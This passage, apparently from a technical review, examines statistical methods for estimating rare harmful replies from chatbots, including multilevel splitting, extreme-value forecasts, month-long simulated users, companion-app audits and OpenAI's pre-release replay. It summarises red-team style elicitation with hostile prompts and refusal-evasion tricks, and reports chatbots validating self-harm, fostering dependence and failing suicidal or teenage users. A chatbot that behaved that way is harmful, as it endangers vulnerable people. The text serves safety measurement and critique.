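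Copying successful cases need not bias the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* proves this for a related method that copies partly written replies. Each copy carries a share of the original's probability, so the expected total stays the same however the tester decides what to copy, as long as the decision uses only information available at that stage.

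As with tilted sampling, the score is the weak point. If the judge labels replies only as harmful or acceptable, the tester has no way to pick the top 100. A graded score can also mislead if some failures come from prompts whose milder variants score low, because the tester will probably discard those variants early and never reach the failures.

### What a new scoring rule changed

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark and also changed how to compare the methods. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty for an error is

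p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high (our calculation). An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by using the true probabilities to fit a correction to each method's estimates, but a tester investigating a real rare failure wouldn't know the true probabilities.

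Parulekar and Liu replace the penalty with

B(p, p̂) = ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 1.5, the formula penalizes underestimates and overestimates about equally if they are off by the same factor, and higher values of α penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

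The splitting method changes the model's activations instead of the words of the prompt, because activations can change in very small steps. The score measures how far the chosen token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. To keep the activations realistic, the method fits a distribution to activations from ordinary random prompts and moves the copied activations within it.

With α = 1.5, importance sampling was no longer the best method. Splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, activation extrapolation beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, and this penalty falls mainly on underestimates. The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer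 estimates that err on the high side.

The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce. The smallest "true" probabilities are uncertain because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu cite the safety of deployed models as a motivation for their work but did not measure it, since they tested only the same tiny models.

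### Splitting on commercial models

Eshra and colleagues obtained their estimates of over-long output in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a splitting method called RareTrap, which needs only prompts and replies. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to convert them into a 40-token prompt from the vocabulary of a small helper model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the method can vary the prompts that survive each stage.

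Length is a convenient score because it rises gradually. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three stages each had a probability of one in ten, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these proportions gives the estimate of 3.4 in 10,000. GPT-5.4 went over the same limit for 1.3% of prompts, but at a different reasoning setting, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's over-long replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have seen no text.

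The prompts were very different from those in ordinary use. A safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts sent to Claude. Changing the helper model changed the distribution of prompts, which altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For an open Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters, the estimated chance of over-long output was 54.5% with one helper and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures only as controlled comparisons, not as rates for real use. In four comparisons with direct sampling on open models, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. The researchers make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

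To apply splitting to harmful replies, a tester needs a graded score for harm. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases this score on how close a reply is to known failures in the activations of the judge model, Llama Guard 3. Splitting then estimates the chance of a high score, and a correction factor converts this into the chance that the judge labels a reply unsafe. The factor has to come from labelled examples of the same kind of prompt. Reusing it for a different style of attack gave an error of about 42%, compared with 2.9% when it was recalculated. A score that works for hostile prompts may therefore need new labels before it works for a lonely user's messages.

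### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

A developer may want to estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt in a test set produces a harmful reply, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities to predict the maximum among many more prompts from the same source.

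The prediction rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the worst flood in a century. Each prompt gets the score ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with its harm probability q. For many distributions, the share S of prompts above a high score ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The highest score among n prompts, ψ_n, is roughly the score that 1/n of all prompts exceed, so ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n.

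Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a harm probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. By our calculation, the forecast is about 3 in 100,000 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 4 in 10,000 for the worst of 100,000.

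In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 of these, Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve was off by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (our calculation). Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

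They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n prompts once. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

Most of these results measure harm by the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single run of the model. This measure misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But 500 replies can't measure probabilities far below one in 500, so this test covered a much narrower range of probabilities.

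The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of prompts to hundreds of thousands, but a large service handles billions. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful if people adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies the forecast to AI agents, notes that safety training that lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the extreme values unchanged. If the forecast was too low before such training, it may still be too low afterwards.

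### Forecasting from paraphrases

Angell and colleagues make a related forecast with better estimates of harm, because importance sampling lets them count any reply that the judge finds harmful. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They tested this on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They estimated F from a random 30%, and the forecasts agreed well with the results on the other 70%.

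This was an easy test. With 25 paraphrases per request and a random split, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests had at least one paraphrase in the 30% (our calculation). The forecast was therefore tested on new wordings of familiar requests, not on new requests. Putting all the paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have been a harder and more relevant test. The second set was also only 2.3 times as large as the first. Because Angell and colleagues read F directly from the observed values, without fitting a curve, the forecast gives zero probability to any prompt worse than the worst one tested.

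The formula also assumes that the n prompts are independent. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%. The chance that 1,000 independent prompts include at least one of these is 63%. If a single user instead sends 25 prompts on each of 40 subjects, and the risk depends only on the subject, the chance is 3.9%. But a user who has a risky subject will send 25 risky prompts (our calculations).

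### The worst prompt and one user's risk

Worst-prompt risk is the highest chance of a harmful reply to any prompt that users send, so it tends to rise as a service gains users, even if no individual's risk changes. It can also stay the same while individual risks differ enormously. Suppose a service has 100,000 users who each send 9,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 million has a 50% chance of a harmful reply, and the rest are safe. The service will almost certainly receive such a prompt, so its worst-prompt risk is 50%, but each user has only about a one in 22,000 chance of a harmful reply. If the other prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply instead, the worst-prompt risk is still 50%, but each user's risk is 8.6% (our calculations).

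The second forecast by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one harmful reply, is closer to per-user risk. It has the same form if n is the number of prompts one person sends and the prompts are that person's own. But if the prompts come from all users' traffic, the forecast treats each user's prompts as a random sample of everyone's. Someone in a months-long crisis would then get the same estimate as someone who sends as many prompts but only asks for recipes.

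A distribution that connects the two must have two levels. The tester first draws a user from the population, then draws that user's messages one at a time, each depending on the conversation so far, including the chatbot's replies. A developer could then report both the average per-user risk and how that risk varies across the population.

Wang and colleagues take a small step in this direction by modelling a "user fleet", in which a fraction η of users are hostile and the rest are harmless. An automated attacker got an unsafe reply from Llama-3.1-8B at a given turn 5% to 25% of the time, and they multiplied this rate by η to get the rate across the fleet. With one hostile user in 1,000, the fleet's rate is 5 to 25 in 100,000. The splitting estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6% on average, though the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. Unsafe replies are rare here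 mainly because the assumed η is small. The harmless group also includes no vulnerable users. Wang and colleagues describe the fleet as a simple rescaling and leave realistic user behaviour to future work.

Angell and colleagues outline a fuller version but haven't run it. A simulated user would write each message in response to the conversation so far, an altered model would write the replies, and the tester would multiply the importance weights of all the replies. Over months of use, this product could become unmanageable. If each weight were 1% too high, the product after 9,000 replies would be too high by a factor of nearly 10³⁹ (our calculation). A tester could limit this problem by using the altered model for only a few replies in each conversation.

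Splitting might suit long conversations better, since it doesn't multiply weights from reply to reply. The tester could copy the conversations that had drifted furthest towards harm and continue each copy with newly drawn replies. Both methods need a way to generate the user's next message, and the estimate is only as realistic as those messages.

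## Can simulated users stand in for months of real conversation?

Simulated users can lead a chatbot into conversations where it tends to fail, but they can't yet show how often real people would have such conversations. The longest of the 2026 safety studies discussed here covered 30 simulated days with at most seven turns a day. That is at most 210 replies, about as many as a heavy user receives in four days. In search and customer service, simulated users were wordier or more cooperative than real ones. Importance sampling works for a single reply, but it works over a long conversation only if the tester alters just a few turns.

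### What a long simulation needs

A language model with a written profile, such as an age, an illness and a reason for opening the chat, can simulate a user for a ten-turn test. Over several weeks, however, this simulated user has nothing new to talk about, no memory of what it said the day before, and a mood that stays the same whatever the chatbot replies. A longer simulation therefore needs events between conversations, memory for both the simulated user and the chatbot, a simulated mental state that changes, and a judge that can review the history.

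Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, built a system with all these parts to test chatbots as companions for children and young adults. They call it TSJ, for Theater-Stage-Judge. One simulated day runs as follows:

1. A language model drafts three possible events for the day from a library of templates, some of which aim to bring out a particular risk while others describe ordinary life. The system picks one event, partly at random and partly according to the simulated person's feelings.
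2. The system retrieves the three most relevant summaries of earlier days and gives them to both the simulated user and the chatbot.
3. The user's mental state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as loneliness or separation anxiety. One model turns these numbers into an inner monologue, and another writes the user's messages from it, for up to seven turns.
4. Afterwards, a model summarises the conversation for later days and adjusts each number by at most 0.2.
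5. A judge model scores the chatbot's behaviour that day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If the score is 0 or 1, the judge searches earlier days for the reply that started the trouble.

The adjustment in step 4 is a language model's guess about how a conversation would affect a person. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) keeps a similar record of the user's state and describes the entries as control variables, not measurements of a real mind. This kind of simulation can show how a chatbot treats someone who is becoming more dependent, but not whether the chatbot would make a real person more dependent.

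Memory in TSJ also differs from memory in a real product, because the chatbot and the user receive the same three summaries and so always recall the same things. In *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), by contrast, the simulated assistant learns about the user only from what the user writes. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates weeks to months of sessions in which facts about the user change or stop being true, which tests whether an assistant still relies on outdated facts.

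Other simulators add features that affect exposure and timing. In *LifeSim* (2026), the simulated user decides before each message whether to continue the conversation. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) let actions have delayed consequences in a shared world. They report fewer near-duplicate actions than with four simpler methods, though the comparison covers a single 60-day run. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) inserts a mental health crisis after 30 sessions, halfway through the simulation, so that the assistant has earlier sessions to remember.

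### Thirty simulated days

Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 risk dimensions, such as whether the chatbot encourages a young adult's independence. Each dimension had three user profiles, with high, moderate and low vulnerability. The researchers ran each combination of model, dimension and profile once for 30 simulated days, for a total of 432 trials and 12,960 person-days. On 100 sample episodes, the judge's ratings agreed well with those of three experts (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

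The chatbots scored lowest on encouraging autonomy (1.92 out of 4) and on helping users connect with other people (2.06), both for users aged 19 to 29. They scored higher on explicit rules, such as protecting sensitive data. These scores fit the concern that a chatbot can avoid forbidden content and still draw someone away from other people.

The comparison between age groups is weaker. GPT-4o played the users aged 3 to 6 and 19 to 29, while two other models played those aged 7 to 13 and 14 to 18. The two groups GPT-4o played had average scores of 2.91 and 2.64, while the other two both averaged about 3.17. The difference may come from the users' ages, the models that played them, or the different companion characters that Shen and colleagues assigned to each age.

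### Does safety decline over the 30 days?

The main claim of Shen and colleagues is that short tests overestimate safety, and that estimates become stable only after about 140 turns, or 20 days at seven turns a day. The claim rests on a curve that compares each trial's average score so far with its score on the first day. If s_t is the score on day t, the curve shows

R_t = the share of trials in which (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_t) / t ≥ s₁

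On day 1, the average so far equals the first day's score, so R₁ is 100% for any chatbot. After that, the curve is almost certain to fall. By day 30, it had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model, with an average of 47% (our calculation).

Random variation alone can produce the same fall. Suppose a chatbot never changes, and each day it independently has a 40% chance of scoring 4, a 30% chance of scoring 3, a 20% chance of scoring 2 and a 10% chance of scoring 1. Its average score is then 3.0, close to the 2.97 average across the four age groups in TSJ. We calculate that the curve would drop to 65% on day 2, 49% on day 5 and 46% on day 30.

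The 4-point limit makes this worse. A trial that begins with a 4 falls below its starting level as soon as the chatbot scores lower on a single day, and it can never recover. If a chatbot scored 4 on a random 95% of days and 3 on the rest, its curve would fall to about 26% by day 30 even though its safety had not declined (our calculation).

Some of the detailed results look like this effect. Shen and colleagues list support for social norms in early childhood among the chatbots' relatively strong areas, yet only 17% of those trials were still at or above their starting level on day 30. Emotional dependence is one of the weakest areas, and its curve stays comparatively high. They interpret low scores with a high curve as a risk that short tests can already detect, but trials that start with a low score also have more room to rise and less to fall. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit the pattern, since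 it had the lowest average score but a slightly below-average curve.

The 20-day result has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues measured how much further the curve fell between each day and day 30. That difference must reach zero at day 30, even if the decline would have continued in a longer simulation. The curve is also a running average, so each new day changes it less, and day 21 contributes only one twenty-first of the average. The curve fell by another 1.39 percentage points after day 20, compared with about 0.3 points in our example of an unchanging chatbot.

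The average score for each day would show whether safety declined, but the main article gives only 30-day averages. The curve is compatible with a decline, no change or a slight improvement. Daily scores would need careful handling because TSJ takes a point off earlier days when it traces a later failure back to them. A simple test would be to compare the averages, without these deductions, for periods such as days 1–5 and days 26–30. Until someone publishes such a comparison, 140 turns shouldn't serve as a standard length for safety tests.

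### Companion apps and simulated teenagers

The other large simulations of 2026 use shorter conversations, but two test finished products. Juneja and Lomidze (*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, 2026) created accounts on Replika, a companion app, for nine simulated people. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and one belonged to the misogynistic incel subculture. Because apps often treat new accounts differently, each simulated person first spent 40 turns getting to know the chatbot, then went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 turns each.

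A GPT-5 classifier labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The total must include the friendly introductions, since the scenarios alone would not produce that many. If hardly any of the introductory replies were harmful, the rate in the scenarios was about 19% (our calculation). Most harmful replies were warm and agreed with something dangerous. In conversations about withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of Replika's replies to the depressed users were harmful. On Character.ai, another companion app, 35.7% of replies overall were harmful.

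Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each about suicide, half with users who had suicidal thoughts and half with users who had a plan. Their test, MIRROR-Eval, covers Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. A judge model checked every reply for harmful behaviour, and one reply could receive several flags. The share of conversations with at least five flags was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.7% for Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3, and between 85% and 92.5% for the Character.AI characters.

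Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 flags per conversation, but the flags were clustered. If they had fallen independently, we calculate that about 75% of its conversations would have had at least one flag and 1.4% would have had five or more. In fact, 46.7% had at least one and 10% had five or more. Part of the clustering comes from single replies with several flags, but it also fits the earlier evidence that some conversations go badly wrong while most don't.

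Studies of the same app can get very different results. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies from Replika when simulated users expressed active suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues counted an average of six flags per Replika conversation when simulated users had suicidal thoughts and 18 when they had a plan. The studies used different judges, definitions of harm and simulated people, and the app may have changed between them. So neither study's results can be taken as Replika's failure rate for suicidal users in general.

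*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how a teenager's own behaviour changes the outcome. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios for users aged 13 to 17, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. They tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns, with and without a system prompt identifying the user as a teenager. The failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these percentages are higher than the failure rate for single conversations would be.

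The prompt reduced the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction to be careful evidently helps less when the chatbot has to notice a danger that the user hasn't named.

| Study | Longest history with one simulated user | Check on realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | 210 turns over 30 simulated days | Experts helped choose the models that played the users |
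| Juneja and Lomidze | About 186 turns on one account (our calculation) | A psychologist chose the profiles; two researchers rated 100 messages for consistency with them |
| Liao and colleagues | 20 turns | Mental health practitioners reviewed the profiles and prompts |
| Mock and colleagues | 20 turns | Four clinicians rated 10 conversations when choosing the simulator, and clinicians later rated 30 more |

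Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their pilot conversations had "converged" by about turn 15. But a conversation between two language models may settle into a pattern by then even if one with a real user would not. All four studies fall far short of the 9,000 replies that a heavy user receives in six months.

### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

The checks in the table mostly test whether a simulated user is plausible and stays in character. In the Replika study, for example, the simulated users filled in standard psychiatric questionnaires and scored in the severe or clinical range, as their profiles required. This shows that the model could play the part, but not that real people with the same illness would write similar messages.

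Clinicians' ratings are only slightly stronger evidence. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. They knew the conversations were simulated, and no teenagers checked the conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental health test, cautions that it is unclear what standard such ratings should use. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

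Studies that compare simulated users with records of real ones find large differences. In search conversations, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users 12.8. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could tell which was which 88% of the time. Simulated sessions were still easy to identify when the simulator was told to be brief or shown examples of real messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

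Most of these differences make the chatbot's job easier. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users were more easily satisfied than real users and gave much more positive feedback. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents in a customer service test succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. With the simulator that gave the highest success rate, the failure rate was about 40% lower than with people (our calculation).

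For rare harm, a simulator's failure to reproduce unusual behaviour may matter more than its average difference from real users. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulators with long records of real users' behaviour and found that they drifted towards a "positive average person" and tended to lose individual differences, negative interactions and uncommon behaviour. If most of the risk is concentrated in a small group of users, a simulator that makes everyone behave like an average person will miss much of it.

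Testers can add the unusual people back, as all the mental health studies do, but then the testers choose how common and how extreme those people are. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the simulated users in their 810-conversation audit as "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". They also cite evidence that simulated people based on data from real individuals can predict behaviour to some extent. Training on real messages seems to help too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that UserLM, which was trained this way, was generally closer to real users, but in the customer service test a version of UserLM gave nearly twice as many identifying details per turn as human customers did.

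None of these comparisons covers a distressed person who talks to a chatbot for months. Simulators could bias risk estimates in either direction, because they are too agreeable by default but testers often instruct them to seek out failures. To measure per-user risk, a simulator has to lead the chatbot to fail about as often as comparable people would, even if it doesn't write exactly like them. The studies of companion apps and teenagers didn't test whether simulators do this.

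### Importance weights over a whole conversation

Even with a perfect simulated user, harmful replies would be rare and most simulated months would contain none. In the extension of importance sampling that Angell and colleagues suggest, the weight of a conversation of n turns is the product of the weights of its replies:

W = [p(x₁ | c₁) / r(x₁ | c₁)] × [p(x₂ | c₂) / r(x₂ | c₂)] × … × [p(x_n | c_n) / r(x_n | c_n)]

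As before, p is the target model's probability of a reply and r is the altered model's. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel out because the same simulated user writes them in both cases. If h is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, the average of W × h is an unbiased estimate of the chance of harm.

The product becomes extremely uneven as the conversation gets longer. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's weight follows a bell curve with variance v, independently of the other turns. The logarithm of W then has variance nv. The effective share of the sample, meaning the fraction of equally weighted conversations that would be just as informative, is

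(average of W)² / (average of W²) = e^(−nv)

A variance of 0.1 per turn is small, since a typical weight is then within a factor of about 1.4 of the middle value. We calculate:

| Turns | Effective share of the sample when v = 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 1 in 148 |
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 210 (the longest TSJ trial) | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 9,000 | about 1 in 10³⁹¹ |

After 100 turns, the average weight is still 1, but half of all conversations have a weight below 0.007. The average depends on a few conversations with enormous weights, which the tester will almost certainly never draw, so most estimates will be much too low. Only the weights of harmful conversations affect the estimate, so a very well-chosen altered model could do better than the table suggests. But these weights would normally also become more uneven as conversations get longer.

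Real weights can vary far more than in this example. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's answers to competition mathematics problems with and without feedback in its context. The average log weight of a whole answer was about 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10⁶¹. The paper concludes that weighting whole answers is infeasible.

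Researchers who train language models have the same problem and often avoid the full product. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard approach of weighting each token separately, which is more stable but only approximates the correct average. That may be good enough to improve a model, but a tester who used it to estimate a one-in-a-million probability would have no guarantee that the answer was even roughly right.

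### Altering only a few turns

Engineers who test self-driving cars also need to estimate rare events in long sequences of actions. They simulate ordinary traffic and change the behaviour of other vehicles only at critical moments. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) writes the altered distribution as

q(x) = q(x_c) · p(x_−c)

where x_c stands for the critical variables and x_−c for everything else, which keeps its natural probabilities p. The natural part cancels out of the weight, so only the critical moments count. In the chatbot example, altering five turns out of 100 would give an effective share of e^(−0.5), or 61%, instead of one in 22,000 (our calculation).

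The critical moments are hard to find. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a method that picks out the most critical nearby vehicle and makes it more likely to do something dangerous. To choose well, the tester needs at least a rough prediction of how likely each manoeuvre is to end in a crash. A chatbot tester could treat a message about self-harm as critical, but would have more trouble with dependence that develops slowly, because no single turn stands out. If the tester picks the wrong moments, the estimate remains unbiased but is no more precise than plain sampling, and possibly less.

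The driving tests make the car's surroundings more dangerous without changing the car. A chatbot tester could likewise change the simulated users' lives without changing the chatbot. Suppose one user in 200 has a mental health crisis within six months, 20% of those users receive a harmful reply, and nobody else does. The per-user risk is 0.1%, so a plain simulation of 1,000 users would produce about one harmful case. If the tester instead gives half of the simulated users a crisis, about 100 of them will receive a harmful reply. Each case then counts as one hundredth of a case, because the crisis is 100 times as common as in reality. The estimate is still 0.1%, but its relative error is about 9%, compared with 100% for the plain simulation (our calculations).

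This method needs only the chatbot's replies, so an outside auditor could use it. But the auditor must know how common such crises are among real users. If the true figure were one user in 50, the risk would be four times as high. *Remembering Is Not Enough* assigns probabilities to different paths of recovery after its inserted crisis and warns that they aren't estimates of how common those paths are among real people. A tester could use such probabilities to compare assistants, but not to calculate per-user risk.

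### Branching from saved conversations

A tester can also save a conversation partway through and continue it many times. Mock and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of a simulated teenager's response to a refusal. When a chatbot refused a request, they copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the refusal in one copy and push back in another. The copies were identical until then, so the difference between them comes from the teenager's response and the chance variation that follows it.

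Without the teen-aware prompt, pushback from the teenager raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 points on mental health diagnoses. When the teenager turned down an offer of outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Each comparison required the chatbot to reach a planned point, such as a refusal, so a chatbot that never refused would be missing from the pushback results.

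The same technique could test whether the relationship itself had made the chatbot less safe, a question that TSJ's curve leaves open. A tester could save the simulated history on day 30, send the chatbot the next message both with and without that history, and draw many replies in each case. If harmful replies were more common with the history, that would be direct evidence that the relationship had this effect.

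Branching also avoids the product of weights. The tester lets the unaltered chatbot and the simulated user talk for months, stops at certain points and uses importance sampling only for the next reply. Each estimate involves a single weight, however long the history is. If the simulation redraws any harmful reply to keep the history safe, the tester can put these estimates into the earlier formula for changing risk and average the results over the simulated histories.

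Estimating the harm probability at all 9,000 replies would take a lot of computation. The tester could instead choose 20 random points per history and draw 500 replies at each. That would add 10,000 replies per user and roughly double the computation needed for the simulation (our calculation). Each point would then represent about 450 replies, so the tester could miss a short dangerous stretch. The studies of long conversations described here haven't tried this combination.

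A tester could also use multilevel splitting on saved histories. With either method, many branches from one history give precise information about one simulated person but very little about anyone else.

Branching a conversation requires access to its full state, including stored memory. A developer has this access, and an outside tester can copy a transcript through a developer interface. An account on a companion app is harder to copy. Most such apps don't offer researchers an interface, so Juneja and Lomidze had to operate Replika through an automated web browser.

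### A guarantee for a defined set of conversations

A tester can put firm statistical limits on the failure rate if the conversations come from a precisely defined distribution. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, C³LLM, in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they collected 100 related but less openly harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. The software then draws a sequence of questions, for example by moving at random from one question to a linked one. In one version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the model just answered and further away if it refused.

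They drew 50 sequences for each goal and type of distribution. GPT-4o judged whether any reply in each conversation revealed the harmful information. They then used the number of failures to calculate a standard 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many failures or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer.

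If none of 50 conversations fails, the upper limit p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p is 7.1%. This was the best result in the study's summary, and Amazon's Nova Premier achieved it on cybercrime under two of the four distributions. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1's typical interval on cybercrime ran from 72% to 94% when some questions included known tricks for getting around refusals.

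Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are far too few to show that harm is rare. If the failure rate were at the upper limit of 7.1% per conversation, someone who had ten such conversations would have a 52% chance of at least one failure, assuming the conversations were independent. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 367 conversations without a failure (our calculations).

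The guarantee covers only the error from drawing a limited number of conversations. It applies to the chosen questions and the stated way of combining them, so it doesn't cover attackers who ask other questions, or ordinary users. It also assumes that GPT-4o's verdicts are correct. If GPT-4o misses one harmful conversation in five, the interval will tend to be too low, however many conversations Wang and colleagues draw. A developer could calculate the same kind of interval for simulated users with months of history, but it wouldn't account for the difference between simulated and real users, and drawing more simulated users wouldn't reduce that difference.

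## Can replaying real conversations predict failure rates before release?

Replaying real conversations can predict how often a new model will fail in common ways, averaged over all users. OpenAI's forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it later measured, although one was 21 times too low. The method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it doesn't show how failures add up for one person.

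### From old conversations to a forecast

A developer with millions of past conversations doesn't need simulated users to write the messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses such conversations to test a model before release:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model.
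2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
5. Have a judge model check every reply for each listed failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
6. Freeze the forecast and the judge's instructions.
7. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

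Because the same judge grades both sets of replies, any consistent mistake it makes affects both the forecast and the measured outcome. A forecast can therefore correctly predict how often the judge will flag replies and still be wrong about how often they are harmful.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of misleading behaviour, such as inventing facts.

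The sample left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people tend to use temporary chats for their most sensitive conversations, the forecasts could be too low for those conversations (our inference).

Williams and colleagues blinded only their GPT-5.4 forecasts; they made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

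### Predicting whether failures become more common

The replay was better than OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, at predicting which failures would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts on which earlier models failed, and it covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Within those nine, there were 13 cases in which the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

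Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance (our calculations).

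### Predicting the rates themselves

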